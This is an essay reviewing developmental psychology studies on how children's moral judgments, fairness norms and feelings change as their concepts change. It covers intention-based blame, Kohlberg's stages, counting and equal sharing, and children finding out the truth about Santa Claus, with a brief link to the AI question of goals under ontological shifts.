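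The story doesn't mention the boy's intention, so a child has to assume that he would have kept the cupcake if he had known about it. Ochoa and colleagues stated the intentions in their stories. In one, Bobby wants to make Jacob happy by giving him a container with a kitten inside. While Bobby is away, the kitten changes places with a skunk, and Bobby hands Jacob the skunk. In other versions, Bobby wants to upset Jacob and gives him the kitten by mistake. Among 64 children, five-year-olds who understood Bobby's mistake rated him by what he had intended, but four-year-olds who understood it generally did not. In a second study, with 109 children and simpler stories, the four-year-olds also judged by intention.

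Both groups still had trouble matching rewards and punishments to intentions, which is consistent with Cushman and colleagues' claim that punishment lags behind. Adults mentioned the character's state of mind in 88 per cent of their explanations for a reward or punishment. Children did so in 39 per cent of theirs, whether or not the children did well on questions about false beliefs.

Many children acquire the concept of false belief before they use it to excuse people. During that interval, a girl can know that the boy had no idea about the cupcake and still blame him. She may not yet have connected his ignorance with whether he deserves blame, or she may not think his ignorance matters. Learning to excuse him would look like a change in her values only in the second case.

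### Whether the question produces the shift

Some later story experiments have design problems too. In two widely cited experiments, which Charles Helwig, Philip Zelazo and their colleagues published in 1996 and 2001, young children judged acts almost entirely by their results. Strangely, so did adults. In one story, Kevin wants to scare his friend Rob with a tarantula but gives him a puppy by mistake. The experimenter asked, "Is it okay for Kevin to give Rob a puppy?" An adult could sensibly say yes and still think badly of Kevin.

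Nobes, Panagiotaki and Bartholomew (2016), in *The influence of intention, outcome and question-wording*, repeated these experiments with 138 English children and 31 adults. Each person heard four stories. The experimenter used the original question for two of them, and for the other two she asked whether the character was "good, bad or just okay". The share of judgments that followed the result instead of the intention was 96.3 per cent with the original question and 25.7 per cent with the new one. The table gives the share at each age.

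| Age | "Is it okay to…?" | "Is he good, bad or just okay?" | Punishment, after the new question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 97% | 46% | 45% |
| 5–6 | 95% | 29% | 47% |
| 7–8 | 95% | 16% | 30% |
| Adults | 98% | 12% | 19% |

Studies that used the old question greatly underestimated young children, but the wording doesn't explain the whole shift. Under the better question, the share of judgments that followed the result still fell from 46 per cent at ages four and five to 16 per cent at seven and eight. The last two columns also resemble the Boston results. The youngest children treated goodness and punishment alike, and from five or six, children's judgments of goodness followed intentions more closely than their judgments of punishment did.

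The table does not support the idea that one judgment limits the other. Nobes and colleagues mention another experiment in which children's judgments of punishment depended more on intentions when the punishment question came first, the opposite of what Cushman and colleagues found. Judgments of wrongness may well change before judgments of punishment, but the reason is uncertain.

A child who says that a well-meaning girl should get into trouble may be predicting what parents do when they find the damage and can't know what she intended, rather than making a moral judgment. So the experimenters asked children who had judged punishment by the result what should happen if the parents did know. Among the youngest, 72 per cent of the answers switched to following the intention. The researchers warn that the question may simply have reminded children of the intention, and they didn't try a similar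 reminder of the result.

Nobes and colleagues also suggest that a child may blame John for carelessness, since he could have opened the door more gently. In an earlier experiment, children were less likely to blame someone if the story said that she had been careful. Cushman and colleagues reply that the careful characters' accidents also had a different cause. A girl who holds a puppy securely drops it because it jumps, so a child who cares only about who caused the harm would excuse her too. If the carelessness explanation is right, though, a four-year-old already judges people by their state of mind. She only has to learn a non-moral fact, that accidents also happen to careful people.

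Margoni and Surian think the change is in children's self-control. They start from experiments in which babies watched puppets help or hinder each other. Eight-month-olds preferred a puppet that tried to help over one that tried to hinder, whether or not the helper succeeded. Margoni and Surian argue that it would be odd for a child to judge by intentions as a baby, lose that ability as a preschooler and then acquire it again. They think the preschooler still has the concept but can't hold back the more obvious response to a bad outcome, such as a broken mirror. In *Conceptual continuity in the development of intent-based moral judgment* (2020), they gave children practice in producing answers, and three-year-olds then judged by intentions. Older preschoolers did so without the practice.

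Other findings also suggest that task difficulty is part of the explanation. *Preschoolers Focus on Others' Intentions When Forming Sociomoral Judgments* used live puppet shows in which children could see what the characters were trying to do. Four-year-olds judged by intentions even when the results conflicted with them. Three-year-olds didn't tell the puppets apart until the bad one had tried three times to get in the way. Nobes and colleagues cite research by Marine Buon and her colleagues, which found that adults also judge more by results when they are busy with a demanding task.

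But the argument from babies is less secure than the experiments with preschoolers. Margoni and Surian model it on the claim that infants understand false beliefs, and the evidence for that claim has since weakened. A baby who reaches for one puppet may like it without judging anybody. Margoni and Surian's earlier study, *Children's intention-based moral judgments of helping agents* (2017), tested 404 children aged four to eight and found the same shift in judgments of people who help. For failed attempts, though, children credited good intentions at an earlier age than they blamed bad ones. A general weakness in self-control doesn't obviously explain this difference by itself.

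The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Cushman and colleagues accept that preschoolers, and perhaps babies, react against somebody who tries to do harm. They suggest that young children respond to certain acts, such as shoving a person, as bad in themselves. Jack's accident doesn't trigger this response because he did no such act, but the broken mirror triggers a different one. To excuse him, a child has to treat the absence of a bad intention as a reason. It is still unclear whether that takes a new concept or only better control over an old one, so the case for conceptual change is weaker here than it is for weight and density.

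### Kohlberg's stages and preschoolers' rules

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg extended Piaget's approach to adolescents and adults. He presented people with moral dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug that could save his dying wife, and sorted the reasons they gave into six stages. People at Stage 1 reason about obedience and punishment, at Stage 2 about their own interests and fair exchange, and at Stage 3 about pleasing and helping others. At Stage 4 they reason about law and social order, and at Stages 5 and 6 about principles that a society's rules ought to respect.

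In 1983, Anne Colby, Kohlberg and their colleagues published results from a study that had followed the same boys for about twenty years. Macmillan's *Changes in moral reasoning from age 10 to 24*, a textbook graph based on their data, shows Stages 1 and 2 declining sharply in early adolescence. Stage 3 rises and then falls, while Stage 4 grows steadily into young adulthood. Stage 5 increases but remains rare.

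If the stages describe what people care about, then a typical boy in the study replaced his values at least once, and perhaps twice, worrying about punishment at ten, what others thought of him at fifteen and the law at twenty-four. This would be strong evidence against the claim that values survive changes in concepts, because the study followed the same boys as they grew up.

Kohlberg scored the reasons boys gave for their judgments, and those reasons can change without a change in what the boys care about. A ten-year-old may dislike stealing because he can imagine how upset the shopkeeper would be, but say "you'd go to prison" because that is the sort of reason he knows how to give. Cushman and colleagues also caution that adults' explanations often miss the real basis of their judgments. Kohlberg's sample was all male and mostly from well-off families, and critics have argued that his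 theory is biased against women and other cultures.

Elliot Turiel and Judith Smetana challenged the idea that children start out thinking acts are wrong only because adults forbid or punish them. They distinguished moral rules, such as the rule against hitting, from conventions, such as rules about what to wear to school. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the act would still be wrong if there were no rule against it. If the idea were right, young children should treat hitting and wearing pyjamas to school as the same sort of offence. But in 1981, Smetana reported that preschoolers, including three-year-olds, already treat the two kinds differently.

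The distinction also affects how people weigh intentions. Proft and Rakoczy (2018) found that both children and adults gave more weight to an offender's state of mind when he broke a moral rule than when he broke a convention. So a three-year-old's morality includes something besides obedience, and it could be the same thing that an adult has. It could also come from teaching. Parents probably talk about the victim's feelings when a child hits somebody and about custom when she eats with her hands, and she might learn the difference from what they say.

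Smetana and Kohlberg could both be right about what they measured. A three-year-old knows that hitting is worse than bad manners, but that is an easy case. Kohlberg's dilemmas involve conflicts between moral considerations, and the way people resolve such conflicts may keep changing long after they learn that hitting is wrong.

### The mirror at four and at eight

Suppose a four-year-old girl hears a story about Jack and says he is naughty for breaking the mirror. At eight she hears it again and says he isn't, because he was only trying to put the ball away.

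Perhaps the child always cared about harm, and only her beliefs about people changed. At four, she didn't want people's things to get broken, and she blamed whoever broke them. At eight, she dislikes the damage as much as ever, but she has learned that what a person is trying to do is a better guide to whether he is likely to break things, so she is better at working out whom to blame.

Or perhaps the thing she cared about changed. When she was four, "naughty" meant causing something bad to happen, and Jack clearly was naughty. Now that she is eight, it means wanting something bad to happen, so Jack no longer counts as naughty. She still uses the word just as disapprovingly, so she and her parents may think that she has always been against naughtiness, which would be retrospective labelling.

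In the English study, when the question was about the act and its result, nearly everyone at every age agreed that it is bad for an animal to be hit, whatever the person intended. This judgment seems to stay constant while the judgment of the person changes. Averages like these can't show that any one child kept the judgment that harm is bad, and a child who says it's not okay to hit an animal may only be repeating a rule. Still, a four-year-old's disapproval of Cliff, who broke nothing, shows that she cared about more than results from the start.

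It is less certain that she cared about harm. Cushman and colleagues describe two experiments that tested whether children object to hitting when it does no harm. In one, young children mostly said it was acceptable to hit an animal that likes being hit. In the other, they mostly said it was wrong to hit a person who can't feel hurt. If the girl objects to hitting itself, her concern for harm may have come later, or may never have been the basis for her judgments.

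The old way of judging doesn't disappear, either. Cushman and colleagues give the example of two nannies who thoughtlessly leave babies in hot cars. One car happens to have its vents open, so the baby is unharmed, but in the other car the baby dies. Adults tend to think the two nannies acted equally wrongly, but would punish the second much more. The four-year-old's response to Jack survives in adults' ideas about punishment, though their judgments of naughtiness have moved away from it.

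Like that of the girl who loved heavy things, this girl's old value may favour neither of the later ideas. At four, most of the naughty children she knew had meant to do harm and had done it, so her disapproval fitted both ideas equally well. Jack's case is one where harm and the intent to harm don't occur together. A longitudinal study could ask the same child about such cases at both ages, including whether she thinks she should be punished for her own accidents. Colby and her colleagues followed the same boys for years, but the boys were about ten when the study began, and by that age most children excuse Jack.

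## Sharing experiments on number and fairness

A child's idea of naughtiness is a moral idea, so when it changes, it is hard to say whether her values have changed too. Fairness should be an easier case because the concept that changes is number, which is not a moral idea, although the child's wish for fair shares seems to depend on it. A girl who thinks that everybody should get the same number of sweets has to know what it is for two piles to have the same number, and many three-year-olds probably don't. Her position is close to that of de Blanc's agents, whose goals use the terms of a model that they later replace.

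### Learning what numbers are

When a toddler recites the numbers up to ten, her parents may think she knows them, as Sarnecka and Wright (2011) note in *The Exact-Numbers Idea*. Psychologists use a harder test, the Give-N task, which Karen Wynn introduced around 1990. An experimenter asks a child for N things and sees how many she hands over. In *Solving the knowledge-behavior gap*, Chernyak, Sandham and colleagues (2016) used about ten toy ducks and a basket that stood for a pond. The experimenter asked for one duck, then for three. After that, she asked for one more duck if the child had been right and one fewer if the child had been wrong. The test ended when the child had twice succeeded at one number and twice failed at the next, or had twice put six ducks in the pond.

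Children improve at this in a regular order. At first a child gives one duck when asked for one, and a handful when asked for any other number. Some months later she can also give two, and later three, though she may have been able to recite the numbers up to ten all along. Then she becomes able to give any number she can count to, rather than learning five, six and seven one at a time. She has grasped the cardinal principle, that the last word in a count gives the number of things in the set. Children who have reached this point are "counters" here, and the rest are "non-counters", however well they recite.

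Carey thinks the jump is a conceptual change. Before it, a child has two ways of handling quantity, which babies also have. The child can keep track of up to three or four things, and she can see roughly which of two large collections has more. Neither ability lets her think of exactly seven. While she learns "one", "two" and "three" by attaching them to small sets, the rest of the counting list is only a rhyme to her. Eventually she notices that the next word in the list goes with a set that has one more thing. If she concludes that this pattern holds for the whole list, every word in it comes to stand for an exact number.

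In the 1970s, Rochel Gelman and Randy Gallistel argued that children know the principles of counting from the start and make mistakes only because counting is hard to carry out. *Re-visiting the competence/performance debate in the acquisition of the counting principles* (Le Corre et al., 2006) describes evidence against this view. In a 1974 study, many children who correctly counted five to seven objects could not then say how many there were, so difficulty with counting doesn't explain their failure. Other children answer with the last word of their count because they have learned that adults accept it.

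Lance Rips and his colleagues raised a different objection in 2006. They argued that the pattern Carey describes doesn't determine what the child has learned. It fits ordinary numbers, but also a system that starts over, as the hours do on a clock. A child who had only the pattern could not know which system she was learning, so she either had the idea of number already or still lacks part of it when she passes Give-N. Jara-Ettinger, Gibson and colleagues (2016), in *Native Amazonian children forego egalitarianism in merit-based tasks*, also think that learning to count and learning the ideas behind it are probably separate processes, although they happen at around the same time.

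If Gelman and Gallistel are right, a toddler's idea of equal shares already includes exact numbers, and counting only gives her a way to check them. If Carey is right, a three-year-old can't yet think that two people should get exactly seven sweets each. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues cite research by Izard, Streri and Spelke that supports Carey, in which young children did not realise that swapping one member of a set for another leaves its size the same, or that adding one changes it. Hyde, Mou and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the role of symbols in preschool numeracy*, trained preschoolers with number words and an abacus and found initial evidence that such symbols improve their thinking about exact equality.

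### What the early norm was about

A child can divide sweets equally without any idea of equal number, by giving one to her brother and one to herself until none are left. Researchers call this dealing. Pepper and Hunting (1998), in *Preschoolers' Counting and Sharing*, made it hard for children to count the items or judge the shares by eye, and the children found other ways to keep their place, such as using one recipient to mark the start of each round. Pepper and Hunting also cite Davis and Pitkethly's 1990 argument that preschoolers will deal things out in a structured situation without knowing that dealing is enough to make the shares fair.

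Olivier Frydman and Peter Bryant studied the same gap in 1988. According to Chernyak and colleagues, they found that younger children who have shared things out don't always remember that each recipient has the same amount. A good test of whether a child understands what dealing achieves is to count one share in front of her and ask how many are in the other. *The mathematics of sharing* (2015) describes this test with four- and five-year-olds, who first divided single and double blocks between two characters. The double blocks make the test harder, because a child who mechanically gives one block to each character may leave one with twice as much. Most of the children who shared correctly could also work out the number in the second share. Many children therefore understand what dealing does at four or five, but many also become counters at that age.

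Babies seem to expect some kind of equality much earlier. *Fairness informs social decision making in infancy* reports that infants between 12 and 15 months look longer when someone divides things three to one rather than two to two. Schmidt and Sommerville (2011), in *Fairness Expectations and Altruistic Sharing in 15-Month-Old Human Infants*, studied similar reactions and also gave the infants a chance to share. Buyukozer Dawkins, Sloane and Baillargeon (2019), in *Do Infants in the First Year of Life Expect Equal Resource Allocations?*, found that nine-month-olds expect two puppets to get a cookie each and are surprised if one gets both. An earlier experiment found no such expectation at six or nine months.

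These infants could be expecting several different things, which give the same answer for very small numbers.

| What the child expects | Two to none | Three to one | Eleven to nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody goes without | Surprised | Not surprised | Not surprised |
| The shares look about the same | Surprised | Surprised | Probably not surprised |
| The shares have exactly the same number | Surprised | Surprised | Surprised |

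The result with nine-month-olds fits every row. The result with three and one rules out the first row for older infants, but not the second. Someone who cannot yet represent exactly eleven could not hold the expectation in the last row for a division of eleven to nine, so on Carey's account the early norm is probably about rough equality, or about everyone getting a turn. Longer looking also shows only that an infant expected something else, not that the infant cared about it.

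Infants do not always expect equal shares. *Social Influences on Early Fairness Expectations in Toddlers* cites research in which 19-month-olds found equal shares unexpected when one person had worked harder than the other.

### Knowing the rule and keeping the stickers

Young children often don't follow the early norm, whatever it is about. Smith, Blake and Harris (2013), in *I Should but I Won't*, tested 102 children aged three to eight at a Boston science museum. Each child got four stickers in a favourite colour, so an equal split would be two. Some children could put any number of them in an envelope for a child who would visit later, and the others said how many they ought to give. In a second study, 59 more children predicted how many they would give.

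| Age | Gave | Said they should give | Predicted they would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 0.50 | 1.76 | 0.94 |
| 5–6 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.37 |
| 7–8 | 1.71 | 2.00 | 2.09 |

Children of every age endorsed equal sharing, but only the oldest came close to practising it. The younger children thought the rule applied to them as well as to others, and they did not expect others to break it. The youngest guessed, on average, that another child had left them 2.82 stickers. Children of the same age predicted that they themselves would keep more than half, so the younger children don't seem to have meant to be fair and then given in to temptation.

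Two games measured how well the children could control their impulses. In one, they had to say "night" when they saw a sun and "day" when they saw a moon. Older children had better control, but this did not explain why they shared more. *Priming Behavioral Control Enhances Sharing in Preschoolers* concludes the opposite, based on an experiment in which preschoolers shared more after researchers primed them to think about controlling themselves. Both could be right. The museum task may have required little self-control, since keeping a sticker that already lies in front of you requires no action.

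Smith and colleagues think that the norm stays the same and that children give it more weight as they grow. Among the children whose reasons the researchers could classify, 81 per cent of the older ones cited fairness or kindness, against 20 per cent of the youngest. Statistically, these reasons accounted for the whole link between age and sharing. But a child who has just kept all four stickers is unlikely to say that she did it to be fair, so her reason may tell us little beyond what she did. The researchers accept that children may invent reasons afterwards. The study also compared different children instead of following the same ones as they grew, and only 11 three- and four-year-olds were in the group that could actually give stickers away.

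The experimenters chose four stickers so that even the youngest children could picture an equal split without much counting. If that worked, a poor grasp of number can't be the main reason children gave away half a sticker on average. Someone who can't tell two from three is likely to give too much about as often as too little.

### Counting and equal shares

Chernyak and colleagues still think that number matters. In their first experiment, 73 children aged between two and a half and five and a half divided toy dinosaurs between two toy animals, four on one trial and six on another. The children got none themselves, so they had no selfish reason to divide them unequally. In the second experiment, 92 children divided stickers between themselves and a puppet that the experimenter described as very sad. The children then did the Give-N task with the ducks.

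The children divided the items equally on 68 per cent of trials when they had no stake in the result, and on 56 per cent when they did. Sharing at random would give an equal split about a third of the time. In both experiments, the odds of an equal split were nearly five times as high for counters as for non-counters. Older children also shared more equally, but age was no longer a significant predictor once the researchers controlled for counting.

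The first experiment supports this less firmly than the second. When the researchers added counting to their analysis, the estimated effect of age fell by only about half, and their test of whether counting explains the effect of age just missed the usual threshold for significance. In the second experiment, the effect of age fell by more than three-quarters and the same test was clearly significant.

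When children in the second experiment divided the stickers unequally, they gave the puppet more than half on 42 trials and kept more than half on 39. Children who want to be fair but can't manage it should err in both directions like this, whereas selfish children should have kept more nearly every time. This seems to contradict the museum study, where young children were plainly selfish. The most likely reason for the difference is that the puppet was sad. Chernyak and colleagues chose a sad puppet because an earlier study had found that it gets preschoolers to share, so they had already weakened the selfish motive that Smith and colleagues measured, and skill makes more of a difference once most children want to share.

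*Explaining early moral hypocrisy* (Chernyak, Harris and Cordes, 2019) makes the same argument. Its first experiment closely resembles the one with the sad puppet and may use the same children, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation. In a follow-up, which the researchers describe in Motherly's *Why your preschooler isn't sharing*, children aged two to five saw a selfish and an equal way of dividing sweets and pointed to the one that ought to happen. Most chose the equal one, older children somewhat more often, and counting skill made no difference. Learning to count therefore seems to affect how well children follow the norm of equal sharing, but not whether they accept it.

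Children in the main experiment tended to say that they had given "the same" to each recipient, whatever they had done. The researchers take this as a sign that even the youngest know they should share equally. But "the same" could equally be a loose term for a three-year-old, covering any division in which both sides get a good few. If so, a child and her mother may both say that the shares should be the same without yet agreeing on which shares count as the same.

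Correlations can't show that counting causes equal sharing, since bright or attentive children may be better at both. Chernyak, Harris and Cordes (2022), in *A counting intervention promotes fair sharing in preschoolers*, studied 316 children aged between two and a half and five and a half. They found that counting skill was linked to fair sharing even after they allowed for age, working memory and self-control. Working memory and self-control were not independently linked to fair sharing. The researchers then gave some children a five-minute counting intervention and others a control activity. Children who had the intervention shared more fairly afterwards than before.

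This is the only experiment here in which researchers changed the children's use of number, so it deserves the most weight on whether counting causes fairer sharing. But it doesn't test whether fairness survives a conceptual change, because children take a year or more to reach the cardinal principle, and a five-minute lesson can't have taught it to many of them. The lesson probably prompted them to use what they already knew. They may also have inferred from it that the friendly adult was interested in numbers. Chernyak described counting as "a behavioral tool" for sharing fairly, in remarks that Exchange Press reported, and children can start using a tool without changing their aims.

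A tool of this kind might improve any kind act that involves quantities. Sohail, Dunfield and Chernyak (2021), in *Dissociable Mechanisms for Diverse Prosocial Behaviors*, tested this with 85 children aged three to five. In each of two tasks, the children had ten stickers in front of them. In one task they could share with a sad puppet. In the other, a puppet needed exactly five stickers to finish a puzzle but had knocked the box out of its reach. Nearly all the children shared, and nearly all helped. Children who counted better shared more equally, but they were no more exact when they helped. Sohail and colleagues conclude that counting has a special role when a child has to balance two people's claims.

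The result for sharing is fragile, though. Better counters were not more likely to give exactly five, which was the test the researchers had planned. Counting predicted only how close a child came to five, and that unexpectedly depended on the order of the tasks. Among children who did the helping task first, each step up the Give-N scale brought them about half a sticker closer to five. Among those who shared first, counting made almost no difference, because the poor counters shared about as evenly as the good ones. So children who can't count can come close to equal shares in some conditions, but it isn't clear which.

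### Tsimane' children

In rich countries, nearly all children learn to count at about the same age, so researchers can't easily separate the effect of counting from everything else that happens around the fourth birthday. The Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon, learn to count in the same steps, but later and at much more varied ages. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues tested 70 Tsimane' children between three and twelve.

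An interpreter told each child about two children who went to pick bananas. One worked hard and brought back 18, while the other did not and brought back four. The child then divided either four or ten paper cookies between them. The researchers left out nine children who could not say who had worked harder, and five who gave the harder worker less. This table includes only the remaining children.

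| | Equal shares | More to the harder worker |
|---|---|---|
| Four cookies, non-counters | 8 | 9 |
| Four cookies, counters | 3 | 9 |
| Ten cookies, non-counters | 11 | 5 |
| Ten cookies, counters | 3 | 8 |

Altogether, 42 per cent of the non-counters and 74 per cent of the counters rewarded the harder worker. (The paper's text gives the two figures for non-counters the wrong way round, but its list of individual results is clear.) The difference was statistically significant for ten cookies but not for four.

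Many non-counters already rewarded the harder worker, and with four cookies slightly more than half of them did. So the children do not seem to exchange equality for merit when they learn to count, although it first looks that way. Other studies also found that young children take merit into account. In *Young Children Consider Merit when Sharing Resources with Others*, Kanngiesser and Warneken (2012) had children collect coins with a puppet and then divide the rewards. Three- and five-year-olds kept fewer stickers when they had contributed less, though few gave away more than half when the puppet had done more. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues also cite a study in which three-year-olds favoured the harder worker when the experimenter made equal shares impossible, for instance by giving them one big cookie and one small one.

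So the non-counters probably thought that the harder worker deserved more, but had no way to decide how much more. Dealing out cookies one at a time always produces equal shares, but no simple routine produces seven and three. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that children want an exact method they could justify to others, and fall back on equality because it is the rule they can reliably carry out. Their results fit this well. Of the 20 non-counters who understood the story and had ten cookies (the table leaves out four of them, who gave the harder worker less), 11 divided them exactly five and five. They could hardly have done this by eye, so counting can't be necessary for equal sharing. The counters did not divide strictly by merit, either. Most gave the harder worker six or seven of the ten cookies, while a division in proportion to the bananas would give about eight.

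The researchers conclude that counting explains the difference, because neither age nor years at school predicted how children divided the cookies. But the evidence for this is limited. In the group with ten cookies, where the effect was clearest, the counters were about nine years old on average and the non-counters about six and a half. The statistical adjustment for age is based on 56 children, and the estimated effect of counting could be anything from almost nothing to very large.

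Schooling is a greater worry. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition in an indigenous Amazonian group*, a study of the same people, found that reported schooling was an important factor in children's progress with number. *Children use algorithm induction to discover patterns in data* notes that Tsimane' schools vary widely and many children attend irregularly, so it treats basic counting as a better measure of schooling than years at school. If that is right, the children who could count may also have spent more time with teachers who reward effort, and may have learned to divide by merit there. Preschoolers' readiness to reward effort also varies elsewhere. *Preschoolers' Understanding of Merit in Two Asian Societies* reports more of it in China than in Japan.

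### Rough and exact equality

Most of these results fit the view that a child's values stay fixed while the child gets a better tool for acting on them. Children judge equal division to be right whether or not they can count. When they want to share, their mistakes are as often generous as selfish, and a few minutes with numbers improves how they share. Concern for merit fits this view too, since it appears well before counting. The change that Smith and colleagues found between the ages of three and eight is different. Children came to act on a norm they had endorsed all along, and the task was too easy for number to matter much. Their concern for fairness grew stronger, but nothing in the study connects this to a new concept.

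If Carey is right, a child cannot want exactly equal shares of more than three or four things until she understands exact numbers, so that wish is harder to see as a value she already had. Before then she had a vaguer wish, perhaps that nobody should have much more than anybody else. Afterwards she objects when her brother gets eleven sweets and she gets nine. An adult who remembers her insisting on "the same" as a toddler will say that she has always cared about equal shares, but she used to mean something vaguer by it.

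She may have arrived at the exact norm by herself, because it is an obvious way to make the vague one precise, or she may have learned it from others. Sohail and colleagues cite research by Chernyak showing that parents often talk about numbers when they teach children to share. A child who hears "two for you and two for your sister" every week learns the number words and the norm together. We can't tell from the experiments which happened, because researchers tested each child within a single period and nobody recorded what she thought about eleven and nine before she could count.

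Researchers could make such a record with children who can't count yet. An adult scoops out two heaps of sweets that look alike and offers the child a way to check them, such as setting out the sweets in pairs. A child who already cares about exact equality should want to check, and should be unhappy if one sweet is left over, while a child who cares only that the heaps look alike has no reason to. If a child doesn't check at three but counts the sweets unprompted at five, her norm has become more exact along with her idea of number.

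In one respect, fairness is easy to carry across this change, because exact equality rarely conflicts with rough equality, whereas weight and density can conflict. If all the sweets are the same size, two shares with exactly the same number also look about the same, so the norm of exact equality adds judgments in close cases and overturns few of the old ones. A child has to choose between equal numbers and equal amounts only when the sweets differ in size, and a norm she formed by looking at heaps may well favour equal amounts.

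## Surveys and interviews on losing belief in Santa Claus and other beings

In the changes described so far, a new concept replaced the old one. The girl came to see her dog as an animal rather than a person who barks, and "the same" came to mean an exact number. A child who finds out about Santa Claus learns that someone she may have loved never existed, so no better account of him replaces the old one.

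Losing belief in a being could be the hardest test for a value, since nothing is left for the value to be about. But Wei Dai argued in 2012 that losing faith in God, which others had offered as an example of an ontological crisis in humans, is fairly mild. A believer who becomes an atheist drops the gods from her picture of the world but keeps herself, other people and lifeless matter, so everything else she cares about is still there under its old description. Wei Dai contrasted this with a picture of the world that contains only particles, in which neither she nor anyone else is a basic thing.

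In de Blanc's terms, suppose every state of the believer's old model, O₀, specifies how many gods exist, possibly zero. Her new model, O₁, contains only the states with no gods. Each new state is also a state of the old model, so the map φ can leave it unchanged, and the translated goal U∘φ is the old goal applied to fewer states. She may find all of these states disappointing, but her goal can still rank them, whereas the robot's goal could not rank states described in terms of particles.

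Others in the same discussion were less sure. One commenter thought it far harder to deal with something that turns out not to be real than with something that turns out to be made of smaller things. Apples made of atoms are still apples, and a goal about apples can become a goal about certain arrangements of atoms. Another commenter imagined a person who considers God's displeasure so bad that no amount of anything else could outweigh it. Almost any two choices differ at least slightly in how likely they are to displease God, so this concern decides nearly all her choices. When she stops believing in God, her other preferences have to decide everything, though they have hardly ever mattered before and she may not know what they are.

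Few children care about Santa that much. He resembles Wei Dai's gods in another way, because an eight-year-old who stops believing in him keeps the same concept and can still think and talk about him. His case can therefore show what happens to a feeling when a child stops believing in its object, but not whether a value survives conceptual change.

### Finding out about Santa

Children are less certain about Santa than about most real things. Scientific American's *From Dinosaurs to Disney, Children Take Cues from Adults* describes a study in which 176 Australians aged two to eleven rated how real different figures are. They rated Santa less real than dinosaurs but more real than SpongeBob. According to *The child's pantheon*, the paper reporting the study, nearly 41 per cent of the children who answered questions about Santa said they had seen him in real life. Belief falls quickly in the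 early school years. McGill Office for Science and Society's *When Kids Learn the Truth About Santa, Anything Can Happen* cites a late-1970s study in a Texan university town, where 85 per cent of four-year-olds, 65 per cent of six-year-olds and 25 per cent of eight-year-olds believed in him.

*Encounter with reality* (Anderson and Prentice, 1994) interviewed 52 children who no longer believed in Santa Claus and gave their parents a questionnaire. The children had generally worked out the truth by themselves at about seven, and most of their reactions were positive. The parents, who had strongly encouraged the belief, mostly described themselves as sad. Prospect's *The Santa Claus Delusion* adds that 80 per cent of the children had doubts before they found out, and that 75 per cent said they had not stopped trusting their parents.

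Mills and colleagues (2024), in *Debunking the Santa myth*, questioned 48 children aged six to fifteen, 44 of their parents, and a separate group of 383 adults who looked back on their own childhoods. The average age of disbelief was about eight. Many children had investigated whether Santa was real. In McGill's account, cousins poured flour at the foot of the chimney to catch his footprints, and a child signed a letter to him with a nickname and got a reply addressed to their full name. About a third of the children and half of the adults reported some negative emotion on learning the truth, though it generally didn't last long.

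The share of children who felt bad is uncertain. Prospect gives it as 45.8 per cent, which is exactly 22 of the 48, while McGill reports that a third felt sad and one in six angry. The lower figure may therefore count only sadness, and the higher one any bad feeling. With so few children, a third in the sample is compatible with a true share anywhere from a fifth to nearly a half, so children and adults may not differ.

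For *Why Santa but not witches?*, Yoo, Jiang and Rosengren (2025) interviewed 39 American parents of young children in 2012 and surveyed 486 online in 2024 about fantasy figures in general. Santa was the figure most of the parents had believed in.

| Who answered | Felt something negative | How long the reaction lasted |
|---|---|---|
| 48 children (Mills and colleagues) | 33% or 46% | Usually short, but up to a year for some |
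| 383 adults (Mills and colleagues) | About half | Usually short |
| 27 parents who remembered, interviewed (Yoo and colleagues) | 44% | Not asked |
| 405 parents who remembered, online (Yoo and colleagues) | 50% | Less than a few days for 78% of those who could say |

Close to half of the children in the study by Mills and colleagues also said they had felt happy, some because they had been right and some because they knew the presents would keep coming. The adults who remembered only bad feelings tended to have found out later than others, abruptly, and from someone else. Among both children and adults, those whose parents had done more to promote Santa were more likely to have felt bad.

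Sadness and anger probably mean different things here. An angry child is usually angry at her parents for lying to her. A sad child may miss Santa himself, in which case she still cared about him for at least a few days after she stopped believing in him. The researchers asked how people felt about the discovery but not how they felt about Santa, so it is unclear whether that feeling lasted. The sadness may have passed because she stopped caring about him, or because she stayed fond of him as a character in a story.

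### What people can remember

All of this evidence comes from memory. The children were often recalling events from years earlier, and the adults from decades earlier. None of the studies recorded what a child felt before she found out, so none can rule out retrospective labelling.

Childhood memories can also be vivid and wrong. *Unringing the bell*, a paper on false memories, describes how Piaget clearly remembered his nanny fighting off an attacker who tried to kidnap him when he was a small boy. As an adult he learned that she had made the story up. He stopped believing in the attack, but he could still picture it.

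People also forget things that didn't affect them much. The figure for bad reactions in the online survey excludes 81 of the 486 parents because they did not remember how they had felt. If none of them had minded, the share who felt bad would be 42 per cent instead of 50. On the other hand, parents who now encourage their own children to believe in Santa have a reason to remember that the truth did them no harm. Ninety per cent said that their childhood beliefs had not affected their relationship with their parents.

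The samples are not typical of people in general. Anderson and Prentice's article rests on a 1987 dissertation, so its interviews are almost forty years old. According to The New Republic's *Surprising Academic Data on What Happens When Kids Learn the Truth*, Anderson and Prentice recruited 52 families to discuss their experience of Santa, and families with painful memories may have been less willing to take part. Yoo and colleagues warn that the parents they studied were mostly white, Christian and well educated. Their online sample came from a site that pays people to answer surveys, which makes it less likely that only enthusiasts took part.

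### The custom, the magic and the presents

The clearest thing to survive the loss of belief in Santa is the custom of celebrating him. The vast majority of the children and adults Mills and colleagues questioned said they would celebrate him with their own children, or already did. In the online survey, 88 per cent of parents had believed in Santa and 85 per cent now encouraged their child to. Parents who had reacted badly to learning the truth were no less likely than others to encourage such beliefs, though more than half of all the parents expected their child to feel something negative on learning it.

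A custom can outlast the value a child first attached to it. A girl of five may leave out biscuits because she wants Santa to come, and at thirty-five leave them out because she wants her son to be excited. The parents most often explained that such beliefs are a normal part of childhood or that they are fun, and about half mentioned family or cultural tradition. These are an adult's reasons for encouraging a belief in a child, and the parents could have picked them up from other parents. Parents who thought their own childhood beliefs had been good for them were more likely to encourage such beliefs in their children. Their fondness may have lasted, but people who have decided to keep up a custom also tend to speak well of it.

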